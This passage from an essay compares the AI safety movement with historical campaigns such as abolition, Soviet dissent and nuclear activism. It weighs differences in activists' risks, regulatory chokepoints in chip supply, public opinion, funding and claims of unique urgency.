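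AI may help with safety research. If Cotra is right that researchers at Anthropic are working about ten times faster, safety researchers might speed up as well. But AI has improved most at tasks with answers that a computer can check, and it is hard to check whether a powerful system is trustworthy. Safety research could therefore fall further behind even while it gets faster.

This difference makes the lessons about persuasion less useful. A campaigner who studies how the abolitionists collected 400,000 signatures will learn how to win time for researchers, but not how the researchers should use it.

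### Comfortable activists

Larisa Bogoraz was exiled for protesting, and Ringelblum's colleagues were murdered. AI safety workers in democracies seldom risk anything comparable. Jacob Coxon made headlines around the world when he resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, and two months later he spoke to more than 100 demonstrators outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Giving up shares or a career is a real sacrifice, but it usually leaves a person free and comfortable.

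The 70 signatories of Szilard's petition are the closest historical match. Szilard's point that people who risk little have less excuse for silence also applies to most AI researchers.

AI safety workers' personal safety weakens the lessons about endurance. Someone who finds it hard to stay hopeful in a well-paid job can admire Liu Xiaobo, but does not face his problem. Personal safety also makes activists less persuasive. Observers could see that Bogoraz meant what she said because she was punished so severely for saying it. They have less reason to believe a person who warns of extinction while receiving a bonus from the company responsible for the risk. But a movement that does not ask its members to risk prison can recruit many more people.

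### Differences that help

Several of the differences favour AI safety. Douglass counted 400,000 slaveholders, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Most of the advanced chips they depend on come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which relies on machines that only one Dutch company makes. Governments could regulate a few large companies and their suppliers far more easily than they could have inspected thousands of plantations. This advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability.

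AI safety workers can also reach powerful people. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown, whereas no Caribbean planter is known to have asked Parliament to make the whole sugar industry use fewer slaves. Lay would have welcomed such access to powerful people, although Niels Bohr's meeting with Churchill shows that it can achieve little.

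The public is already uneasy about AI, even without counting any hidden support. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, which is very unpopular. But extinction ranked last among people's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic.

The movement has money too, much of it from a few donors. Clarkson spent most of his savings, while an AI safety researcher can often get a grant. But the industry has far more money. Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. Some safety donors also got rich from AI, and they may be reluctant to fund a campaign against the companies that made them their money.

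### Every movement thinks it is unique

Historians could fairly object that activists always believe their own cause is different from earlier ones and more urgent. George Kistiakowsky wrote in the early 1980s that there was not enough time left before the world exploded, and more than 40 years later it has not exploded. Leaders can also use a claim of unique urgency to excuse overwork, silence doubts and justify tactics they would condemn in anyone else.

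The objection is a good reason for suspicion, but it cannot show that every such claim is false. Kistiakowsky may have been right about the danger and lucky about the result. A difference matters to a lesson if it changes a condition that the lesson depended on. Lack of time, for example, undermines a plan that relies on the next generation, but it does not affect the reasons for telling the truth or looking after an exhausted colleague.

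Most of the eight differences have a fairly close precedent. AIDS activists needed a scientific discovery, nuclear campaigners feared a disaster that had not happened, and members of the Manumission Society profited from the slavery they opposed. Only the permanent loss of humanity's whole future has no precedent, and it could not have one, because nobody would have been left to describe it. AI risk is unusual mainly because so many familiar difficulties occur together.

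Anyone who sets aside a historical lesson because AI is different should check from time to time that the difference still holds. Lifland and his colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply in under three months, and new evidence could move them back just as quickly. Someone who stopped training successors in November because they thought there was no time would then have made a bad mistake.
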